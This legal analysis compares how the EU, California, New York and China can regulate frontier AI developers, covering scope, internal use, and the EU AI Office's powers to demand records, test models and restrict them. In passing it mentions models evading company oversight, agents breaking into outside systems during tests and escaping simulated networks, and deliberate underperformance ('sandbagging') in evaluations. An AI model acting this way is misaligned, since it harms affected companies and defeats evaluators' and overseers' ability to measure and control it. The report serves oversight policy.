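# Legal enforcement powers over frontier AI developers in the EU, California, New York and China, 2023–2026

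## The four laws and how they came about

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Between 2023 and 2026, four governments adopted rules that apply to such companies. The European Union's AI Act regulates many kinds of AI and includes a chapter on general-purpose models. California's SB 53 deals only with frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it. China has no single AI law, but its regulators have issued a series of narrower rules. The most important of these for companies that offer large models to the public is a set of measures on generative AI from 2023.

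### Duties, powers and their use

A duty is something a company must do, such as publishing a safety plan. If the company doesn't do it, a regulator may use its legal powers, such as the power to demand the missing documents, ask a court for a fine or order a service offline. A regulator may also have a power and never use it against any company.

In China, for example, Article 17 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) imposes a duty on any provider (the company that offers the service) whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 21 gives regulators the power, where no other statute sets a penalty, to warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If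 the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. As for enforcement in practice, in April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of AI services, began a nationwide campaign that covered failures to file, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. But its civil penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under SB 53. The amended RAISE Act has the same gap.

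In Europe, developers' duties took effect a year before the power to fine them, and during that year companies had little to fear from Brussels if they ignored their obligations. The European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* applies the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which covers fines for the companies that provide those models. The law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* that the Act's investigatory powers should not apply in full from August 2025 either.

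Using a power also takes staff and money. When California's legislators were considering SB 53, their fiscal analysts could not firmly estimate the cost of enforcement, because it depended on whether the Attorney General brought any cases.

### The four laws in brief

**China.** The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Their stated purpose, in Article 1, is to promote the healthy development and regulated use of generative AI while protecting national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company that develops a model and keeps it in-house. Their filing procedure comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022. Legal 500 calls this piecemeal method a "small-incision" approach. The National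 People's Congress put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Its stated aim is the safe development and use of AI across the EU. Frontier developers fall under its chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers of the most advanced of these, which the Act classes as models with systemic risk, have extra duties to address large-scale harm. The Commission's AI Office supervises all providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems.

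**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. In the act's opening findings (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), legislators wrote that they intended to create "more transparency" and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

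**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its declared purpose has nearly the same wording as California's. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports and write rules, and large frontier developers will pay its costs. The Attorney General may sue for penalties, as in California.

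### From the first rules to the veto of SB 1047

President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, two and a half months after China's measures took effect. The order directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs and safety tests. A later president can revoke an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as one of 78 measures listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). An order from June 2026 brought back some similar tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the later order's oversight of advanced models as voluntary, with no licensing and no approval before release. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping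 AI safety bill* (2025), Congress had not settled on national standards when New York's governor signed RAISE, and in the meantime California and New York were in practice setting the rules for the whole country.

California's first attempt was much tougher than the law it eventually enacted. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and both chambers passed it at the end of August 2024, four weeks after the AI Act entered into force. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to build in the means to shut a model down completely before starting to train it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have required an outside auditor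 to check each developer's compliance every year.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to its scope. SB 1047 covered models according to the cost and computing power of their training, which he argued could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so would have put strict standards on a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. However, he accepted that California might have to act alone and called for "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors.

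*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the technology industry had also lobbied intensely to defeat the bill. It is hard to know how much this influenced Newsom, but his objection about size looks weaker in hindsight. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, has the same computing-power threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Three trade associations complained about this and pointed out that Newsom's expert group had advised against judging developers by their size. If the threshold had been the main obstacle, the same objection should have applied to SB 53. His call for evidence holds up better, because the expert group's report came between the two bills.

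### What SB 53 left out

Newsom convened that group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, after the veto, and it published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for Assembly members before their vote, describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as a very light-touch approach. The bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but sets no standard their answers must meet.

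The regulator's biggest loss was the injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to block the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 doesn't ban such a release, and the only remedy it provides for breaches of its publication and reporting duties is a civil penalty, which the Attorney General must win in court afterwards. Courts can still issue injunctions under SB 53 to protect whistleblowers, and the act leaves remedies under other laws untouched. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek damages, including punitive damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. SB 53 caps penalties at a fixed and much lower amount.

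SB 53 also gives the state fewer ways to find out what is happening inside a company. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol and audit report on request, and would have required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance each year. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but no clause entitles the Attorney General to request it, and the law requires neither an audit nor a signed statement. SB 53 also omits the planned Board of Frontier Models, whose nine members would have had the final say over regulations on which models the law covered. It no longer requires data-centre operators to check who is renting enough computing power to train such a model, or to be able to cut that customer off.

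Earlier drafts of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, and set a maximum penalty ten times that of the final law. Legislators removed all three in the last weeks before the final vote and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the resulting bill, and in its letter favoured disclosure requirements over the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The trade associations wanted further changes, including at least 60 days for a company to correct a violation before the state could penalise it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists several industry groups that opposed the bill to the end.

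SB 53's strongest provision makes a large frontier developer liable to a penalty if it breaks its own published framework. Promises that had been voluntary became enforceable, but the provision is limited because each company decides what to promise.

### New York follows, and Europe begins to enforce

New York's legislature passed its own version of RAISE in June 2025, before SB 53 was law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with the exact wording of California's law, and legislators then negotiated some stricter provisions back in. In December, a week after Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment followed in 2026, repealing the original article and putting a new one in its place (New York State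 Senate, *S. 8828*).

Most of the new article repeats California's law with small changes, some of which matter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. They must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, a phrase missing from California's text. The new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which no Californian agency can do under SB 53. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called some of these provisions a "marked departure" from California, which seems right for reporting and rulemaking. The two laws agree on the central point, since neither lets the state keep a dangerous model off the market. The bill's sponsors, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), said that opponents had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken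 it.

The last of the dates comes from the EU, which amended the AI Act's timetable in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The rules for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, but the date for general-purpose models did not change. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

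| Law | Regulator | Date of effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (China) | CAC, with other government bodies | 15 August 2023 | In effect |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (EU) | AI Office | Duties: 2 August 2025; enforcement: 2 August 2026 | In effect and enforceable |
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 1 January 2026 | In effect |
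| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in effect |

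## Which companies and models each law covers

The EU and China regulate AI that a company offers to other people, while California and New York regulate companies that train very large models, whether or not they release them. This difference matters a great deal for a model that a laboratory is still testing or keeps for its own staff, but little for a popular chatbot, which falls under the rules of almost every place where the public can use it.

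### The EU's two classes of model

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other systems or applications. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computation in training as a rough proxy. A model should normally qualify if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, takes roughly that many operations. The test is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 operations purely to transcribe speech falls outside the definition, and an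 unusually versatile model below the threshold falls inside it.

Frontier developers easily pass this mark, so the category that matters to them is the model with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Revenue is irrelevant, so a start-up with no customers could have the same duties as Google once it put such a model on the market. Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, the capabilities needed to meet it rise as the technology improves. The Commission can adjust the training threshold through a delegated act.

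The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the total will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations. A company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on its safeguards to make this case, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage.

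The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Under Article 52(4), it may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, if it finds, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. A provider that disagrees with a designation based on the annex can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The power to designate seems useful because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Neither California nor New York gives a regulator a similar power.

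Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. In 2025, the Commission thought few modifications used that much. Releasing a model as open source removes some duties for ordinary general-purpose models, but not for models with systemic risk.

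### Foreign providers and older models

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Placing on the market means making a model available there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. A company can do this by offering a download, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app or an interface that lets other firms' software use the model. OpenAI in San Francisco therefore has the same duties as Mistral in Paris, and must also appoint an EU representative before it places a model on the market.

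A foreign laboratory can avoid the Act by keeping its model out of the EU. If the laboratory clearly rules out use in the EU but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the provider.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This extension should matter less over time for the leading laboratories, which replace their main models quickly. However, the Commission treats as one model everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities). A company still selling updated versions of a model from early 2025 might therefore claim the later deadline for them.

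### California and New York: computing power and revenue

The main definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word. A frontier model is a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. Both laws can therefore cover a company from the day it starts a large enough training run, months before it has a product to sell.

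The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers counts affiliates, including parent companies, so Google DeepMind meets it even if its own revenue is small. A well-funded independent laboratory with few customers can fall below the threshold, however capable its model. In both states it would still have to publish basic information about the models it releases and report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't need a frontier AI framework. New York originally used computing power to identify the developers with the heaviest duties and switched to revenue in the 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

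California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers, which is difficult at present because laboratories often don't publish how much computing power they used. New York's new office will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements with it, but a company that wrongly believes it is exempt won't appear there.

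New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This excludes very few released models, since a company that serves the American public also serves New Yorkers. California's SB 53 has no such clause, and Morrison Foerster concludes that it may apply to developers outside California. That question matters less for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in California.

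New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to researchers there. California has no academic exemption, but the difference is probably small in practice, since few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

**Internal use.** California and New York both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. A model that stays inside the company, or goes only to outside testers, therefore needs no public transparency report. But both laws require a large frontier developer's framework to cover the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews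 its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively in-house.

Every three months, the company must send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, so how much the state learns will depend on how thoroughly the company assesses itself. In California, the company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York the state's office has to agree to it.

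### China: services that reach the public

China's Interim Measures apply to generative AI services that the public in mainland China can use, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes if they don't offer such services to the public. Under Article 22, a provider is anyone who uses generative AI to supply such a service, including through a programming interface. A small firm whose app runs on another company's model can therefore be a provider.

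The security assessment and filing duties apply only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Rules from 2018 on security assessments for internet services had already used this phrase to cover forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and any other service that lets the public express opinions or could mobilise people to take specific action. A chatbot that discusses any subject with millions of people easily fits this description, while a tool that helps a manufacturer's own engineers read technical drawings almost certainly does not.

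The Chinese idea of danger is very different from the American one. Whether a provider must file depends on its service's influence over the public, not on whether its model could help someone make a weapon or evade human control. The measures cover foreign services that reach the public in mainland China, and Article 20 allows the CAC to have other agencies block those that break Chinese rules.

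### One laboratory under four laws

Suppose an American laboratory had revenue of $5 billion last year. It sells access in the United States and the EU, but not in mainland China, to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its staff also use a stronger model, from a newer and larger pre-training run, to write software and help design the next model. Customers have no access to the stronger model.

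| Law | Released model | Stronger model used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Covered, as a model with systemic risk | Disputed; depends on what staff use it for |
| SB 53 | Covered | Covered, except for duties that begin with release |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered if developed or operating partly in New York |
| Interim Measures | Not covered | Not covered |

California's law is the clearest on the internal model. In New York, the model would probably count as operating in the state if staff at a Manhattan office used it. If the laboratory kept the model's developers, servers and users outside the state, the law's territorial limit would seem to exclude the model and so remove the duty to send New York assessments of its risks.

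Under the Commission's guidelines, a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if the model is used for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission could reasonably consider maintaining the software behind the company's public chatbot essential. Helping researchers design a future model is less clearly essential. If the company made the internal model by further training one it had already released, the Commission would treat the two as a single model that is already on the market.

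A Chinese company in the same position would have to comply with the Interim Measures for its public chatbot, but not for the stronger model it uses internally.

### Does the AI Act reach models still in testing?

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Taken literally, the second exemption covers almost everything a laboratory does with a new model before anyone starts using it, including tests of dangerous abilities. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

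The Commission nevertheless maintains that a provider's duties begin much earlier. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce its risks from then on. The Commission repeated this in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during laboratories' tests, saying that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

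But elsewhere the European Commission has told the public that research, development and prototyping before a model's release "are not subject to this regulation". The two statements are consistent if the duties apply only to models that eventually reach the market. A company would then need to have managed the risks of any model it releases since pre-training, but would have had no duties for a model it abandoned. This reading creates a problem for a regulator who wants to step in during a test, when even the company may not know whether it will release the model.

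The best evidence for the Commission's view is Article 52(1), which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. A provider may learn this before training is complete, so the duty would make little sense if the Act had no force until release. But the question remains open, because Article 3(3) defines a model's provider as a company that places it on the market. The Commission accepts that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

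Critics of the Commission's reading argue from the Act's focus on products. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moments when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. Such laws protect people from unsafe goods. If a prototype heater burns down the manufacturer's workshop, other laws deal with the fire because the heater never went on sale. Gori did not call testing exempt, and found no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to it. By October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers thought the research exemption put testing out of reach. Even Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and believes Brussels has the powers it needs, spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on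 the EU market".

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A laboratory whose agent escapes from a simulated network and breaks into a real company is not running such a trial, so the Commission could rely on this exception only if a court stretched the definition to include an accident.

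*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act can also apply to a model once a company's staff begin to use it for their work. To do useful work, a model normally needs software, tools and permissions around it, and together these make up an AI system. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies it "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. The provider would then have the same duties as it would for a model on public sale. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover simple internal systems but not the most capable ones.

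Recital 97 is the weak point in Pistillo's argument because it also excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Yet under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Both sides can therefore quote the recital, which can only help to interpret the Act's articles, not override them. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo's argument also requires some use in the EU, so a laboratory might weaken it by denying its European staff access to the model.

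Even if the argument succeeds, a laboratory could still claim that its internal work is exempt as scientific research under Article 2(6). The Act does not define the term, but recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo draws the boundary by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, where scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. On this reading, small experiments that train a model to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault would be exempt, but using AI to build a more capable commercial model would not. The distinction is sensible, but Pistillo notes that other authors have compared the Act with the EU's data protection regulation, where scientific research has a broad meaning that includes technological development and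 privately funded work. That definition would suit the laboratories much better.

These arguments do little to extend the law to a new model that staff are only testing. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published Pistillo's paper, accepts that Article 2(8) excludes experiments, pre-training and later training before any deployment, internal or external. The Commission regards a test version of a model already on the market as the same model, so its case for covering that version is stronger than its case for covering an entirely new model. Whether the law covers a new model depends largely on when testing ends and internal use begins, which only the laboratory will know at first.

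## The EU's powers to demand records, test models and restrict them

Once a provider has placed a model on the EU market, most of these doubts about scope disappear, and the AI Office can use its full powers. Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. An Irish or German authority therefore can't bring its own case against OpenAI under that chapter, but it can ask the Commission to use these powers if it needs that help to supervise AI systems.

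A small software company in Lyon might sell a research assistant for biologists, built on an American laboratory's model with systemic risk. If the company notices after an update that the model will help users make a virus more dangerous, despite safeguards promised in the laboratory's documentation, it can complain to the AI Office. In theory, the case could end with a fine or with the laboratory taking its model off the EU market.

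### How a case begins

The AI Office can check whether providers comply with the Act without waiting for a complaint. Article 89(1), as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, lets it take "the necessary actions to monitor" compliance, including whether providers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet the Act's duties.

Much of this monitoring is informal. The AI Office calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with companies "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It has held these dialogues since August 2025 and planned to continue them after its enforcement powers took effect, using those powers where talking was not enough. A company that refused to talk at all might breach its general duty under Article 53(3) to cooperate with the Commission.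 According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could probably fine a provider for breaching that duty alone.

**Complaints.** Article 89(2) gives downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that build AI systems on a model, the right to complain. In its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks them to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information to assess the alleged breach. The complaint can concern any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. These include documentation and a copyright policy for all models, plus risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk.

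The company in Lyon can't complain anonymously, although the Commission promises to treat the complaint as confidential. Its whole product depends on the laboratory it would be complaining about. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, warned that a provider might retaliate by worsening access, raising prices or ending the service. Uuk wanted an explicit rule that protects complainants' identities.

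The final procedural rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), contain no such provision, but they let complainants express their views before the Commission closes proceedings that began with their complaint. Some people who work with a provider, including its staff, can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Scientific Panel can also start a case by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the criteria for systemic risk. Because a reasoned suspicion is enough, the panel can act on published research or its own tests. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*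 (2026).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel, at least 31 experts, to approve an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from the date the alert is complete to decide whether to use its powers, but it can postpone that date by asking for more information. Legislators expected alerts to "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (European Commission, *Recital 163*), but the AI Office can also close an alert without taking any action.

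The panel must go through the AI Office to get documents from a company. At least a third of its members must authorise one of them to ask the Office, which decides whether a request to the company is necessary and proportionate. If the Office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. The rules on closing an alert contain no such requirement, which is odd, since an alert about a dangerous model is more serious than a request for documents.

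Members of the public cannot start a case directly. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests they could do so indirectly by complaining to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account and can ask the Commission to act. It is unclear whether this route works for complaints about models, because the Act may let national authorities consider only complaints about the AI systems they supervise.

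### Requests for information

The first formal step is usually a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, or for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't need a court's permission or evidence of a breach. In the Lyon case, it could ask for the laboratory's biological-risk tests from before and after the update, and for the reasoning behind the decision to release it.

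Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company before sending a request.

The main limit is that the information must bear on compliance. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, points out in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that Article 78(2) restricts the AI Office to data strictly necessary for its work. The Office could not demand a laboratory's entire research archive just to learn how the field was developing.

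If the provider refuses, the Commission may fine it. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine, including ignoring a request or giving a false or incomplete answer. A provider with a safe model could therefore still be fined for hiding a test result. In every case, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials search a company's offices or seize its servers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that coercive measures on a member state's territory must involve national authorities. Those authorities could not use such measures at a data centre in Texas. The AI Office has to rely on what a company hands over, on whistleblowers and on its own tests of the model.

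### Testing the model itself

The Commission can gain access to a model for an evaluation under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it needs one of two grounds:

- It wants to assess the provider's compliance, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

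CCIA Europe wanted the rules to make access to a model a last resort. The first ground can fairly be read that way, since it applies only when documents have proved inadequate, but the second has no such condition. If the Scientific Panel warned that a model could help people make biological weapons, the AI Office could begin testing without first requesting documents or suspecting the provider of a breach.

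Article 92 allows access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which customers' software uses a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's implementing regulation spells out what this can include:

- the source code and the model's weights (its parameters)
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
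- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and possibly more

The Commission must issue a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't obstruct the tests with a very slow connection. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation.

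This depth of access matters because a tester who can only send questions and read answers may miss a great deal. Uuk cites the 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR warned that its set-up was not robust to "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. METR also lacked information it needed to interpret the results. Evaluators who have the weights can train the model further and see which abilities are hidden by its safeguards.

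Uuk also wanted the Commission to have an explicit right to test models without their safeguards. In the Lyon case, a test of the finished product might show only that the laboratory's filters blocked most requests, even though the underlying model could explain how to make the virus. The final regulation does not explicitly grant this right, but its provision on employees' access seems to cover an unfiltered version if the laboratory's safety staff use one.

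The industry associations argued that the Commission had gone too far. CCIA Europe called the access in the draft "unlimited", and BSA (2026), which represents software companies, objected that the list was open-ended and urged the Commission to stay within what legislators had agreed. This objection isn't very convincing, because the Act already mentions source code and leaves the other "appropriate technical means" open. Legislators clearly didn't mean to confine evaluators to an API. The final regulation also requires the access to suit the objectives of the evaluation, so a demand for the weights would be hard to justify if the only question was which language a chatbot used to answer users.

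The Commission may require a provider to switch off logs that record what its evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a provider that watched the tests could adjust the model in response. CCIA Europe replied that logs are a basic security measure and that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect those models against theft. Both concerns are reasonable. If someone stole the weights during an evaluation with the logs off, the provider might never find out who did it. CCIA Europe suggested a controlled testing environment that keeps the logs but hides the evaluators' work from the provider. The regulation allows for such an arrangement.

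The Commission may appoint independent experts to test models, either through an open call or directly from the Scientific Panel. The experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk compared the draft unfavourably with the European Medicines Agency's rules, which bar experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. But Uuk accepted that few people can evaluate frontier models and that many of them work for the laboratories, and so proposed looser rules on past ties until August 2028. A provider can raise concerns about an expert's independence or expertise but cannot veto the appointment.

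A provider that denies access commits a separate breach under Article 101, and the Commission can fine it without proving that the model is dangerous. But a fine wouldn't give the Commission the weights, and a provider that cared more about secrecy than money could pay it and keep refusing access, at least for a while.

### Commitments and measures

If the evaluators confirm the Lyon company's complaint, the AI Office can begin a structured dialogue about what the laboratory should do. If the laboratory offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action", under the European Commission's *Article 93*. The article covers binding commitments only for models with systemic risk.

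Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law. A similar settlement would often suit both sides, because the Commission would get a quick result and the laboratory would avoid a public finding against it. Christoph warns that vague, non-binding assurances would show companies that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

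If the laboratory breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen proceedings it had closed. Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine, so to impose one the Commission would probably have to show that the laboratory had also breached a duty in the Act, or request a measure that the laboratory then refused to take.

The Commission doesn't have to hold a dialogue or accept an offer. Under Article 93(1), it may instead request one or more of three measures "where necessary and appropriate":

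| Measure | Further condition in Article 93 |
|---|---|
| Comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation | None |
| Put risk mitigation measures in place | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it | None |

These conditions are a little strange. The first row omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties for the most advanced models. The Commission can fine a laboratory for neglecting those duties, but it must complete an evaluation before it can demand specific safeguards. It does not need an evaluation to ask the laboratory to take the model off the market.

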